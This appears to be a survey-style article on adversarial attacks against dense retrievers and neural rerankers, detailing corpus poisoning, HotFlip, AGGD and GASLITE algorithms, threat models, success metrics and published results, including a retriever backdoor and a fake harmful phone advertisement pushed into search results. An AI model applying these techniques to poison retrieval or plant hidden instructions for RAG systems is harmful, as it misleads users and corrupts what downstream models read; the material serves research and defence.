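# Adversarial attacks on dense retrieval and neural reranking

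## Neural search in two stages, and what an attacker can change

Neural search ranks documents with trained neural networks, which compare the meanings of a query and a document instead of only counting the words they share. Google and Bing had both adapted such networks for web search by 2020, as Khattab and Zaharia noted in *ColBERT* (2020). Chatbots and coding assistants now also use neural search through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection and a large language model writes its answer from the best passages.

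Anyone who can add text to the collection may want it ranked high. The text could be an advertisement, a false story or, in a RAG system, a hidden instruction to the language model. Web spammers have long tried to raise their rankings by stuffing pages with keywords, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in their survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, consider this spam little threat today because simple word statistics can detect it. A neural ranking model can be attacked differently. It is a mathematical function from text to a score, so an attacker can search for text that raises the score, more or less regardless of what the text says. The result is an *adversarial passage*, one built or edited so that a ranking model places it higher than its content merits.

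### From a query to a ranked list

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) uses the example question "Who is the bad guy in The Lord of the Rings?" The system searches the English Wikipedia, cut into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Before any question arrives, a neural network based on BERT, a language model from Google, turns each passage into a vector of 768 numbers (an *embedding*), and the system stores these vectors in an index. When the question arrives, another BERT network turns it into a vector of the same length. The system then returns the *k* passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's, where *k* is usually between 20 and 100. A passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" can score well even though it doesn't contain the phrase "bad guy".

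A model of this kind is a *dense retriever*. Its two networks learn from pairs of questions and relevant passages. Training raises each question's similarity to its relevant passage, relative to its similarity to a batch of irrelevant ones. All of these passages are ordinary prose, so the network has no training examples of how to embed strings of words that nobody would write. Many of the attacks search among such strings.

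The *k* candidates then go to a *reranker*, a slower model that processes each candidate together with the query and reorders the list. If the passage about Sauron came fourteenth in the first stage, the reranker can move it to first. The search is split into two stages because running a large network over 21 million passages for every query would take too much computation, while running it over a hundred is feasible.

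Liu and colleagues, in a 2024 version of their survey, write both kinds of model as one formula:

$$f(q,d) = g\big(\psi(q),\ \phi(d),\ \eta(q,d)\big)$$

Here $\psi$ extracts features from the query alone, $\phi$ from the document alone and $\eta$ from the two together, and $g$ turns the features into a score. A dense retriever usually has no $\eta$, which makes the stored index possible. This also helps the attacker, because a passage's vector is the same for every query, and one well-placed vector can put the passage at the top of the results for many queries. A reranker has an $\eta$, and the effect of a given phrase on its score can change with the query.

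An attacker's passage must get through both stages, because the reranker scores only the passages that the retriever returns. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, inserted unoptimized malicious text into 11 standard test collections and found that natural queries never retrieved it. Much of the earlier work on hidden instructions had assumed that the text had already reached the language model.

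### Dot product and cosine

"Most similar" needs a definition, and retrievers use two. The *dot product* multiplies the vectors of the query and the passage entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$u \cdot v = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i v_i$$

*Cosine similarity* divides this by the lengths of the two vectors, which leaves only the angle between them, on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

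The dot product and cosine similarity are equal for vectors of length 1, but otherwise they can rank different passages first. Suppose the query vector is (0.6, 0.8), one passage has the same vector, and another has (3, 0). The first passage has a dot product and a cosine of 1. The second has a cosine of only 0.6 because it points in a different direction, but its dot product is 1.8, so a dot-product retriever ranks it first. An attacker can therefore raise a passage's dot product by making its vector longer as well as by turning it towards the query. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025) found in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that dot-product models were more vulnerable than cosine models.

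The networks that produce the vectors have changed since 2020. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* that retrievers built from large language models such as Qwen now dominate the main benchmarks. These models often take the vector from the text's last token (a word or piece of a word), and many put a short task description before the query. The score is still a dot product or a cosine.

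### Lexical search, late interaction and rerankers

Lexical search is the older alternative, and its standard formula is BM25. BM25 scores a document higher for containing the query's words, gives rare words more weight, and corrects for the document's length. It misses synonyms. On real Google questions, Karpukhin and colleagues found an answer in the first 20 passages for 78.4% of questions with their dense retriever and 59.1% with BM25. BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%, on a dataset whose annotators wrote each question while looking at the passage and so tended to reuse its words. Many systems still use BM25 as a first stage or combine its scores with a dense retriever's.

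ColBERT, the model that Khattab and Zaharia introduced, sits between the dense retriever and the reranker. It keeps one vector for each token of a text instead of one for the whole. For every query token it finds the most similar document token, and it adds up these maxima:

$$S_{q,d} = \sum_{i} \max_{j}\ E_{q_i} \cdot E_{d_j}$$

In *late interaction*, the network encodes the query and document separately and compares them only in a final step that takes little compute, so the system can still encode documents in advance. An adversarial passage has to match many query tokens well individually, whereas against an ordinary dense retriever it needs only one good overall vector.

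A *cross-encoder* computes nothing in advance. It takes the query and one document as a single input, lets every word of one influence the representation of every word of the other, and outputs a relevance score. Khattab and Zaharia cite measurements in which BERT rankers of this type needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as earlier neural rankers. They built ColBERT to keep most of the quality with much less computation, and it reranked over 170 times faster than the existing BERT models.

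The newest rerankers are general-purpose large language models that receive the ranking task as a prompt, often with no training for it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Janićijević et al., 2025) compares the four ways of prompting such an *LLM reranker*. In the table, *n* is the number of candidates and *k* is the number of top places to fill in the right order.

| Form | Input to one model call | Output | Calls needed, roughly |
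|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | the query and one document | a score | *n* |
| Pairwise | the query and two documents | the better of the two | *n*² for all pairs, or *k* log₂ *n* with heap sort |
| Listwise | the query and a window of documents | an ordering of the window | *r* · *n*/*s* for *r* passes with step size *s* |
| Setwise | the query and *c* documents | the best of the *c* | *k* log_*c* *n* with heap sort |

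(Heap sort is a sorting method that can find the top few items without comparing everything. Setting it up costs up to about *n* further calls.)

The pointwise score comes from the model's internal probabilities. The system either asks the model whether the passage answers the query and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", or measures how probable the query is as a question about the passage. Podolak and colleagues point out that this rules out closed models that do not reveal the probabilities. According to *SPD* (2026), a paper on faster reranking, pairwise prompting is the most accurate of the untrained forms but the least efficient, and setwise prompting has the best balance of accuracy and efficiency. The form also matters to an attacker because in every form except pointwise, the adversarial passage shares the prompt with its competitors, so its wording can affect how the model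 treats them too.

### What the attacker can see

Published attacks differ in what access the attacker has to the model, how the attacker changes the collection, and which queries the attack targets. These assumptions vary so much that a success rate means little without them.

The *white-box* setting assumes the most access: the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how changing each token would affect the score. Attackers can have this access in practice when the model is open. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that some real search products run on open models, and that one of the small open retrievers they attacked had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025.

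Any other access is *black-box*. The attacker may have an *embedding interface*, a paid service that returns a vector for any text sent to it and nothing more. Chang and colleagues assume this kind of access. It is useful because the attacker can embed both the target query and a draft passage, calculate their similarity, change the draft and try again. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimizing text, includes an experiment that uses gradients for an open retriever and trial and error for an OpenAI model available only through its interface. Cross-encoders cannot provide an embedding interface because they do not produce a separate vector for a document. The nearest equivalent is a reranker that returns its scores.

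An attacker with even less access sees only ranked lists, as any search engine user does. In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this the decision-based setting and consider it the realistic one for web search. They send queries to the target and treat the top results as examples of relevant documents. They use these examples to train a *surrogate model* that imitates the target, then attack the surrogate in the target's place. *SentAttack* (2026) extracts more from the same kind of access. It submits the target query, then submits the returned documents as new queries to collect related texts for a surrogate retriever to encode.

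Finally, an attacker with no access to the target model can only try *direct transfer*, which means building a passage against another model and inserting it unchanged in the hope that it works. Li and colleagues test their retrievers both in this setting and with full access to the weights.

Access to the model is separate from knowledge of the collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker has the weights but cannot read the corpus, and so does not know which passages the inserted one must outrank. Chang and colleagues state that a passage enters the top *k* only if its similarity to the query exceeds a threshold set by the competing documents, which the attacker cannot see. In practice, the attacker therefore makes the similarity as high as possible. An attacker who sees only ranked lists from the live system is better off in this one respect, because the lists show where the passage ranks.

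### What the attacker does to the collection

An attacker can insert a new passage or edit an existing document. *ProGRank* (2026), a proposed defence, counts both as poisoning, but most papers study only one, and the two attacks have different constraints.

In *corpus poisoning*, an attacker inserts their own passages into the searched collection. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) named the attack in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* and listed Wikipedia and Reddit among the open platforms where it could happen. The attacker can write anything in an inserted passage, so it often combines a message they want people or models to read with a *trigger*, a string optimized only to raise the passage's rank. Ben-Tov and Sharif put the trigger after the message, while Chang and colleagues put it before.

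The usual measure of an attacker's effort is the *poisoning rate*, the number of injected passages divided by the corpus size. Injecting ten passages into a corpus of 8.8 million gives a rate of about 0.0001%. Liu and colleagues describe the usual limit in the literature as 10% of the original number of documents, about a hundred thousand times as much.

Someone who edits an existing document usually wants it to go on meaning what it meant. Wu and colleagues replace words with synonyms and require that the new version $d^{adv}$ rank above the original $d$ while staying close to it:

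$$\text{Rank}(q, d^{adv}) < \text{Rank}(q, d) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{Sim}(d, d^{adv}) \ge \epsilon$$

A separate sentence-embedding model measures the closeness. This is the natural setting for attacks on rerankers, where the document is already among the candidates and only needs to move up in the ranking.

Neither action changes the model, unlike training-data poisoning, in which the attacker plants examples that the model learns from. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that trains a retriever to work normally on clean queries but return the attacker's passages when the user makes a grammatical mistake. Deleting the planted passages from the index ends a corpus-poisoning attack, but a model that has learned a hidden rule still has it after the deletion. The two kinds of attack can overlap in practice, since the documents used to poison the training data may also be in the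 searched collection.

### Which queries the attack is for

Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three levels of target. The attacker may target a specific query they know exactly, a concept (such as every question about Harry Potter), or any query at all. For the two broader targets, the attacker has only a sample of the relevant queries, so a fair test uses queries outside that sample.

An attack becomes harder as its target covers a broader range of queries. A dense retriever represents each passage as a single vector, and queries on unrelated subjects point in many directions, so no one vector can be close to all of them. The attacker then needs more passages, typically one for each cluster of similar queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider targeting a concept the realistic case, because a spammer usually knows which users the message is for but rarely knows how they will phrase a question. Many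 papers test a single known query, which is the easiest of the three targets. How realistic that is depends on the setting, since some questions, such as how to submit a travel claim at a particular company, are easy to guess nearly word for word.

### Two meanings of success

Papers on retrievers and papers on rerankers both report an "attack success rate", and they usually mean different things by it. For retrievers it tends to be the *top-k success rate*, the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage appears in the first *k* results. With $Q$ as the set of test queries and $A$ as the set of adversarial passages:

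$$\text{top-}k\ \text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{1}\big[A \cap \text{Top-}k(q) \neq \emptyset\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Zhong and colleagues set *k* to 20, Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly to 10, and Chang and colleagues to 5.

In reranking papers the phrase usually means the *rank-improvement rate*, the share of attacked documents that rise at all. If the attacker edits $N_q$ documents for query $q$, Wu and colleagues define it as

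$$\text{rank-improvement rate} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{i=1}^{N_q} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{Rank}(d_i^{adv}) < \text{Rank}(d_i)\big]$$

Suppose an attacker edits one document for each of five queries, with these invented results:

| Query | Rank before | Rank after | Rises? | In the first ten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 48 | yes | no |
| B | 75 | 51 | yes | no |
| C | 88 | 70 | yes | no |
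| D | 91 | 90 | yes | no |
| E | 34 | 9 | yes | yes |

The rank-improvement rate is 100% and the top-10 success rate is 20%. Document D moved up only one place, but it counts as much toward the rank-improvement rate as document E, the only one that a user who stops at the tenth result would see. The top-10 success rate can also be the higher of the two. If edits move five documents each from third place down to fifth, the top-10 success rate is 100% and the rank-improvement rate is zero.

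Some papers add finer measures. Liu and colleagues list the average number of places gained, which is 16.4 in the example, and the share of attacked documents that end up in the top *k*. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use a very strict criterion for one attack and a very lax one for another. When they edit an irrelevant passage, they count a success only if it ranks first, which none of the five documents above does. When they insert an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, they count any increase in the score, even if the passage doesn't move up the ranking.

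An inserted passage has no earlier rank, so the rank-improvement rate does not apply to it directly. The useful comparison is with the same message without its trigger. Both *TROPT* and Ben-Tov and Sharif run this control, which shows how much of the success comes from the optimization rather than the message itself.

### The test collections

Four collections appear often in this literature. *MS MARCO* (2016) contains about a million anonymized questions from Bing's logs and 8,841,823 passages from web pages. Natural Questions pairs real Google queries with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia. *BEIR* (2021) gathers 18 public datasets from different fields and tasks to test how well models perform on material unlike their training data. The TREC Deep Learning track, which Craswell, Mitra and colleagues describe in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020), supplies test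 queries with careful relevance judgments for a collection of 8.8 million passages and another of 3.2 million longer documents.

The sizes of these datasets affect how to interpret a result. The 2019 TREC track has 43 test queries for each of its two tasks, so one query changes a success rate by more than two percentage points. BEIR's collections range from a few thousand texts to several million. Zhong and colleagues inserted 50 passages into each of several collections, which amounted to about 0.0006% of MS MARCO but nearly 0.6% of ArguAna, a set of 8,600 arguments. Versions of the same dataset can also differ in size. Their version of Natural Questions has 2.6 million passages, while Karpukhin and colleagues searched 21 million for the same kind of question.

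## Building passages from a retriever's gradients

The strongest attacks on dense retrievers use white-box access to write a passage token by token. They start from some text, swap a token to raise the score, and repeat this thousands of times.

Su, Nakov and Cardie calculate in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) that a 30-token passage from a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens can take about 10¹³⁵ forms, far too many to try. The attacks therefore differ mainly in how they pick the few token swaps worth trying.

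### One vector to aim at

The attacker wants a high top-*k* success rate, but a gradient search can't work on that number directly. It depends on competing passages that the attacker may not see, and it moves in jumps, because a passage either makes the first ten results for a query or doesn't. Zhong and colleagues therefore maximize something smoother, the average similarity between the passage $a$ and a set $Q$ of sample queries:

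$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q) \cdot E_p(a')$$

$E_q$ and $E_p$ are the networks that embed the query and the passage. The dot product is linear, so the average of the dot products equals the dot product with the average:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q) \cdot E_p(a) = \Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q)\Big) \cdot E_p(a)$$

A passage's average dot product with any number of queries equals its dot product with the mean of their vectors, the *centroid*. An attacker can therefore compute the centroid once and optimize the passage's dot product with it. Suppose three queries have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), whose mean is (0.8, 0.467). A passage with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has dot products of 0.6, 0.96 and 1 with the three queries, which average 0.853, and its dot product with the mean is also 0.853. This works for cosine similarity too, if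 the attacker first scales every query vector to length 1.

Among passage vectors of length 1, the one with the highest average similarity to the queries points toward their centroid. In the example it is (0.864, 0.504), and its similarities to the queries are 0.864, 0.993 and 0.921. If the tenth-best genuine passage scores 0.9 for every query, the adversarial passage enters the top ten for two of the three. If the tenth-best scores 0.995, it enters the top ten for none, although a passage at (0.8, 0.6) would do so for one. Average similarity is therefore only a proxy for success. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured both during their attack and found a strong positive correlation.

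### Estimating what a swap would gain

Gradients describe small, smooth changes, and text doesn't change smoothly: nobody can make a word slightly more like another word. HotFlip, a method from 2018 for fooling text classifiers, gets around this. A language model first turns each token into a vector (its *input embedding*), and the final score is a smooth function of those vectors. The gradient at one position gives the direction in which moving the token's vector would raise the score fastest. The estimated gain from replacing token $t$ with token $t'$ is then

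$$\text{sim}(q,a') - \text{sim}(q,a)\ \approx\ (e_{t'} - e_t) \cdot \nabla_{e_t}\,\text{sim}(q,a)$$

where $e_t$ and $e_{t'}$ are the two input embeddings. Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the current token's embedding is (0.1, 0.3). Switching to a token at (0.9, 0.1) should gain 0.8 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.44, and switching to one at (0.2, −0.8) should gain 0.27. A single matrix multiplication gives the estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

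The formula would be exact only if the score changed linearly from one token to the other, which it doesn't. When Su and colleagues compared the estimates with the true gains, the best swap ranked first by gradient only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. The gradient is good enough to produce a shortlist, but the attacker then has to run the network on each candidate to find the best one.

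The attack of Zhong and colleagues puts these pieces together as follows:

1. Take a random passage from the collection as the starting text and fix its length at 50 tokens.
2. Pick one position at random and calculate the gradient there for a batch of 64 sample queries.
3. Use the estimate to choose the 100 most promising replacement tokens.
4. Insert each of the 100 in turn, embed the resulting text, and measure its true average similarity to the batch.
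5. Make the best swap if it improves on the current text, then return to step 2.

After 5,000 rounds the attack has tested up to half a million texts. The resulting passages are mostly gibberish with some topical words. One aimed at basketball questions, for instance, contained "bulls" and "russell", the names of a team and a famous player.

### Sharing the queries among several passages

To build one passage for each cluster of similar queries, the attacker usually finds the clusters with *k-means*, an algorithm that divides vectors into a chosen number of groups so that each vector lies near the mean of its group. With two passages for the three queries above, k-means puts (1, 0) in its own group and pairs (0.8, 0.6) with (0.6, 0.8). The attacker then aims one passage at (1, 0) and the other at (0.7, 0.7). If both attacks succeed perfectly, every query has a passage with a similarity of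 at least 0.99, whereas the single passage had a similarity of only 0.864 to the first query.

K-means doesn't guarantee the best split. Ben-Tov and Sharif proved that finding the best split is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. They also compared k-means with other clustering methods and with a greedy method that needs access to the collection. K-means did best overall, although for some models the greedy method was about half a percentage point better when the attacker had fewer than 100 passages.

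### The 2023 results and their reproduction

Zhong and colleagues attacked five retrievers in 2023 and tested the adversarial passages on queries that the attack had not used. Contriever, which was pre-trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, was very easy to attack. A single adversarial passage among 2.6 million reached the first 20 results for 84.2% of the Natural Questions test queries. The other four retrievers almost never returned the adversarial passage when only one was added, but with 500, every retriever returned at least one for at least half of the queries.

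Fifty passages of only 10 tokens each succeeded for 63.5% of queries against Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO. Passages of 20 tokens raised this to 81.6%, and longer ones did no better. With ten passages against Contriever, starting from meaningless filler instead of a real passage lowered success only slightly, from 98.1% to 95.8%. Requiring every passage to open with a fixed conspiracy claim reduced success against Contriever much more, to 11.7% for one passage and 59.6% for ten.

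The attack was weaker against the late-interaction model ColBERT. Fifty passages of 50 tokens reached 11.5% of queries, and lengthening them to 250 tokens raised this to 20.1%. The attack failed against BM25. Maximizing the BM25 score for a group of queries produced passages that repeated one common word, such as "what" fifty times, and none reached the first 20 results for any test query.

Two years later, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code with several random seeds. They also wrote a faster version that targets the centroid of each batch of queries instead of each query separately, which cut the time per passage from about four hours to 15 minutes. The table gives top-20 success rates on Natural Questions, in percent. DPR is the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, with one version trained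 only on Natural Questions and another trained on several datasets. ANCE is another retriever of similar size.

| Retriever | 1 passage, published | 1 passage, reproduced | 50 passages, published | 50 passages, reproduced | 50 passages, centroid version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 80.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5 | 48.4 | 80.9 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 34.5 | 43.4 |
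| DPR, several datasets | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 31.5 |
| DPR, Natural Questions only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 12.0 |

Most of the reproduced figures are reasonably close to the originals. The clear exception is Contriever-MS, where the original paper reports 0.5% with one passage and the reproduction 48.4%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original and asked about it, but had received no answer. A typo in one cell can't be the whole explanation, because the reproduced figures for this retriever are higher throughout. On MS MARCO with 50 passages, for example, the original reports 34.9% and the reproduction 95.3%. Until the gap is explained, the original paper's figures for Contriever-MS are best left out of comparisons.

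The centroid version matched or beat the rerun of the original code on most retrievers, but with one passage its results varied far more between runs. On Contriever-MS it averaged 44.6% with a standard deviation of 21.2 points, compared with 1.3 points for the original code. The reproduction attributes this variation to the random starting passages and to the use of one gradient instead of a sum over many queries. The second explanation is doubtful because, for a dot product, the gradient for the centroid of a batch is the average of the gradients for its queries, so the two versions should choose the same swaps on the same batch.

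Attack success also depends on how long the search runs. Li and colleagues extended it to 20,000 rounds and found that success generally kept rising, mostly for attacks with a single passage. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), a paper on defences, limited HotFlip to 30 candidates per round and 30 rounds, and reports very low success rates. It explains that there were many experiments to run and that the stronger retrievers needed a longer search. Such low rates may be due more to a small computing budget than to a robust retriever.

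### Choosing candidates from the whole passage

HotFlip tries replacement tokens at one random position per round. If none of them helps, the passage stays the same, and a later round may draw the same position and test the same tokens again. Su and colleagues replaced this step in a method they call Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent (AGGD). In their experiments on 30-token passages, HotFlip tests the 150 tokens ranked highest by gradient for one position, while AGGD tests the top five for each of the 30 positions, also 150 in total. If none of these helps, AGGD moves on to the tokens ranked sixth to tenth at every position, and so on down the list. Given the same starting text and queries, the search always takes the same path.

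In 400 trials on Contriever, AGGD's shortlist contained the best candidate found by any method more than 85% of the time, while HotFlip's contained it less than 13% of the time. How much this helped the finished attack depended on the retriever. Against ANCE, one AGGD passage succeeded for 80.9% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 65.7% for HotFlip. On Contriever the two were nearly equal, at 92.5% and 91.1%, and against the DPR model trained on Natural Questions, neither succeeded for much more than 2% of queries.

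Su and colleagues also tested an attack that ignores the gradient and tries random tokens. Its success rate was 80.2% on Contriever and 31.0% on ANCE. Contriever is so easy to attack that a high success rate on it is weak evidence that a method is good.

These figures cannot be compared with those of Zhong and colleagues, because AGGD's tests searched a random sample of 10,000 passages. HotFlip with one passage against ANCE scored 65.7% in this sample and 1.0% in the full collection of 2.6 million. The tests also differed in passage length and number of rounds, but a passage needs a much lower similarity score to enter the top 20 when it has so few competitors.

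### GASLITE

Ben-Tov and Sharif have done the most thorough white-box study so far. Their attack, GASLITE, adds an optimized 100-token trigger to a fixed message. It targets the centroid from the start and uses HotFlip's gradient estimate and exact checks, with three changes.

First, GASLITE makes up to 20 swaps per gradient calculation, while HotFlip makes at most one. In each round, GASLITE calculates one gradient and picks 20 random positions. It goes through them in order, testing 128 candidates for each and keeping the best before moving to the next. Over 100 rounds, this allows 2,000 swaps and about 256,000 exact checks, roughly half as many checks as the 2023 attack.

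An attacker calculates a gradient for a specific text, so the gradient becomes less reliable as token swaps change that text. GASLITE therefore makes 50 copies of the trigger, changes one random token in each, and averages the 50 gradients. The average depends less on any one text, so it should stay reasonably reliable as the swaps accumulate.

The last change deals with a problem that earlier work had ignored. The search operates on tokens, but an attacker can only insert text, which the retriever may split into different tokens. In one example from Ben-Tov and Sharif, the pieces "di", "se", "rc" and "itia" inside a nonsense word came back as "di", "ser", "cit" and "ia". The retriever then embeds a sequence that the attacker never optimized. GASLITE converts every candidate to text and back and discards those whose tokens change. It also bans special tokens, such as placeholders, because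 a real system may treat them as ordinary characters. The 2023 attack often produced such tokens.

To see what each change contributed, Ben-Tov and Sharif removed them one at a time while attacking E5, a popular open retriever, with a single passage about Harry Potter. They measured success on the same queries that the attack had used:

| Version | Cosine similarity to the centroid | Top-10 success rate |
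|---|---|---|
| Full GASLITE | 0.975 | 84.6% |
| One swap per round | 0.973 | 80.7% |
| No re-tokenization check | 0.971 | 74.4% |
| No gradient averaging | 0.966 | 71.2% |
| No averaging, and every query handled separately | 0.822 | 7.2% |

The full version and the one without averaging differ by less than 0.01 in similarity but by more than 13 points in success rate, because the scores of genuine passages are clustered just below the top ones. The bottom row is harder to interpret. Handling queries separately doesn't change the search objective, as the algebra above shows, but it makes every round much slower. The paper also notes that its code favours the centroid version.

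Other details mattered less. The attack worked about as well whether the trigger started from fluent text, random passages or a row of exclamation marks. Placing the trigger before the message instead of after it raised average success by about three points, but the attack kept the message first so that a reader would see it.

### One known query

To test attacks on a single known query, Ben-Tov and Sharif took 50 queries from MS MARCO and inserted one passage for each into the collection. Each passage opened with an unrelated toxic statement, which never reached the top ten on its own. With GASLITE's trigger added, each passage ranked first for its query on all nine retrievers.

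The simplest baseline is *query stuffing*, which copies the query into the passage. These passages reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. The HotFlip attack of Zhong and colleagues succeeded for all or nearly all queries on five retrievers, but it did worse than stuffing on three others. On E5, for example, it succeeded for 35% of queries, compared with 59% for stuffing. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute this mainly to the re-tokenization problem.

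One query asks for the name of the fictional cowboy Hopalong Cassidy's horse. On E5, the correct passage, which gives the name as Topper, had a cosine similarity of 0.905 to the query, while the adversarial passage had 0.976. The adversarial passage contains "cassidy", "horse" and "nickname" among dozens of unrelated words, but not the answer.

### A concept, and any query at all

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested attacks on eight concepts that recur in MS MARCO queries, including Harry Potter, vaccines, mortgages and Boston. For each concept, they gave the attacker half of the queries containing the word and tested on the other half. For the broadest target, they gave the attacker 25,000 random queries and tested on about 7,000 others. The figures below are top-10 success rates in percent.

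| Retriever | Similarity | Concept, 1 passage | Concept, 10 passages | Any query, 100 passages | Any query, simulated perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 | 81.1 |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
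| mMPNet | dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| aMPNet | cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

With ten passages per concept, about one for every 880,000 in the collection, GASLITE reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine retrievers. The paper reports an average of 61% for GASLITE, compared with 16% for the HotFlip attack and 1% for stuffing. The nine figures in the table average 64%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. GASLITE's results ranged from 26.5% on aMPNet to 100% on Contriever, and the variation has to do with vector length and how each model spreads out its vectors.

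The 16% is probably somewhat unfair to the older attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif limited each attack to 4,000 seconds per passage, and HotFlip used all of that time. In the reproduction by Li and colleagues, the original code needed about four hours to finish its 5,000 rounds, though on different hardware. The comparison therefore shows which attack achieves more in about an hour, and the gap might narrow if both could run to the end. Ben-Tov and Sharif also gave HotFlip an advantage by passing its tokens directly to the retriever, which avoided any harm from re-tokenization, but GASLITE still did better with ordinary text.

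The high success rates may partly reflect test queries that nearly repeat the attacker's sample, such as almost identical questions about the price of an iPhone. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore tested again on the 30% of queries least similar to anything in the sample. Success fell from 64% to 57% for iPhone queries and from 72% to 59% for mortgage queries, so near-repeats explain only a small part of the high rates.

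A passage that misses the top ten may still rank fairly high. With ten passages per concept, nearly every query on every retriever had at least one in its first 100 results. In a two-stage system, that is often high enough to reach the reranker.

Attacking all queries at once remains difficult. On MS MARCO, a hundred passages reached the top ten for 18.6% of queries on Arctic and for less than 1% on MiniLM and aMPNet. Only the two Contriever models were easy to attack. The HotFlip attack stayed below 6% everywhere. Success was higher on Natural Questions, at 45.4% for E5. The paper suggests that MS MARCO's queries are harder to target, but the Natural Questions collection is also less than a third of the size, so there are fewer passages to outrank.

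Larger and newer retrievers are also vulnerable. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the concept test on two retrievers built from Qwen language models and on GTE-ModernBERT, a newer BERT-type model. Ten passages reached 43.0% of queries on Qwen3-Embedding, 20.3% on Stella and 53.5% on GTE-ModernBERT. For single known queries, GASLITE scored 100% on all three, although plain query stuffing did too on Qwen3-Embedding. Li and colleagues' 2026 study of retrievers built from large language models found that white-box HotFlip passages of 50 tokens still worked, but results varied widely across retrievers, datasets and numbers of passages. Many of those passages mixed several languages and scripts, since such models have multilingual vocabularies. *TROPT* includes GASLITE among its optimizers, and in its test ten passages in MS MARCO also reached most of the Harry Potter queries.

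### How much better could an attack do?

A low success rate can mean that the retriever is hard to attack or that the search failed to find good text. To separate the two, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a *perfect attack* by inserting vectors at the centroids of the query groups instead of text. For dot-product models, where a vector's length also affects its score, they made each vector as long as the longest 1% of genuine passage vectors. The simulation takes almost no compute, but there may be no real text that produces those vectors.

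In the concept test with ten passages, GASLITE achieved most of the perfect attack's success on every retriever, which the authors call near-ideal, but it fell far short on arbitrary queries. On Arctic, the perfect attack reached 81.1% of queries and GASLITE reached 18.6%. On E5, they reached 47.1% and 9.5%. Good positions for the vectors exist on these two retrievers, but GASLITE couldn't find text whose vectors landed there, so a better search could raise the success rates a great deal without any additional passages. On MiniLM and aMPNet, even perfect vectors reached only about 1% of queries, so an attacker would need many more than a hundred passages, however good the search.

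A real attack can outperform the simulated perfect attack. The centroid maximizes average similarity, but as the three-query example showed, this doesn't always maximize the number of top-ten places. K-means may not split the queries in the best way. On dot-product models, a real passage can also have a longer vector than the simulation allows, as many did against Contriever.

### A phone brand that does not exist

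Harry Potter queries have no competing advertisers, so Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried a crowded market, with E5 as the retriever. They invented a phone brand and wrote an advertisement that presents deleting the owner's most important photos and setting alarms for 3 a.m. as features. A language model wrote 150 questions that a phone buyer might ask, such as which phone has the best battery. To make the competition harder, the researchers added 200 passages promoting real brands to MS MARCO, some of them direct answers to such questions. The attacker saw half of the questions, and the researchers tested the attack on the other half.

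Ten plain copies of the advertisement never appeared in the top ten. Attaching GASLITE's triggers put the invented phone there for 76.2% of the test questions. The iPhone appeared for 77.5% before the attack, and words associated with it occur in about 115,000 passages of the collection. After the attack, the iPhone fell slightly to 75.0% and Google's Pixel fell from 68.8% to 65.0%, while Samsung's Galaxy stayed at 82.5%. The invented phone could join the top ten without pushing the other brands out, because the list has room for several brands and the measure only counts whether a brand appears somewhere in it.

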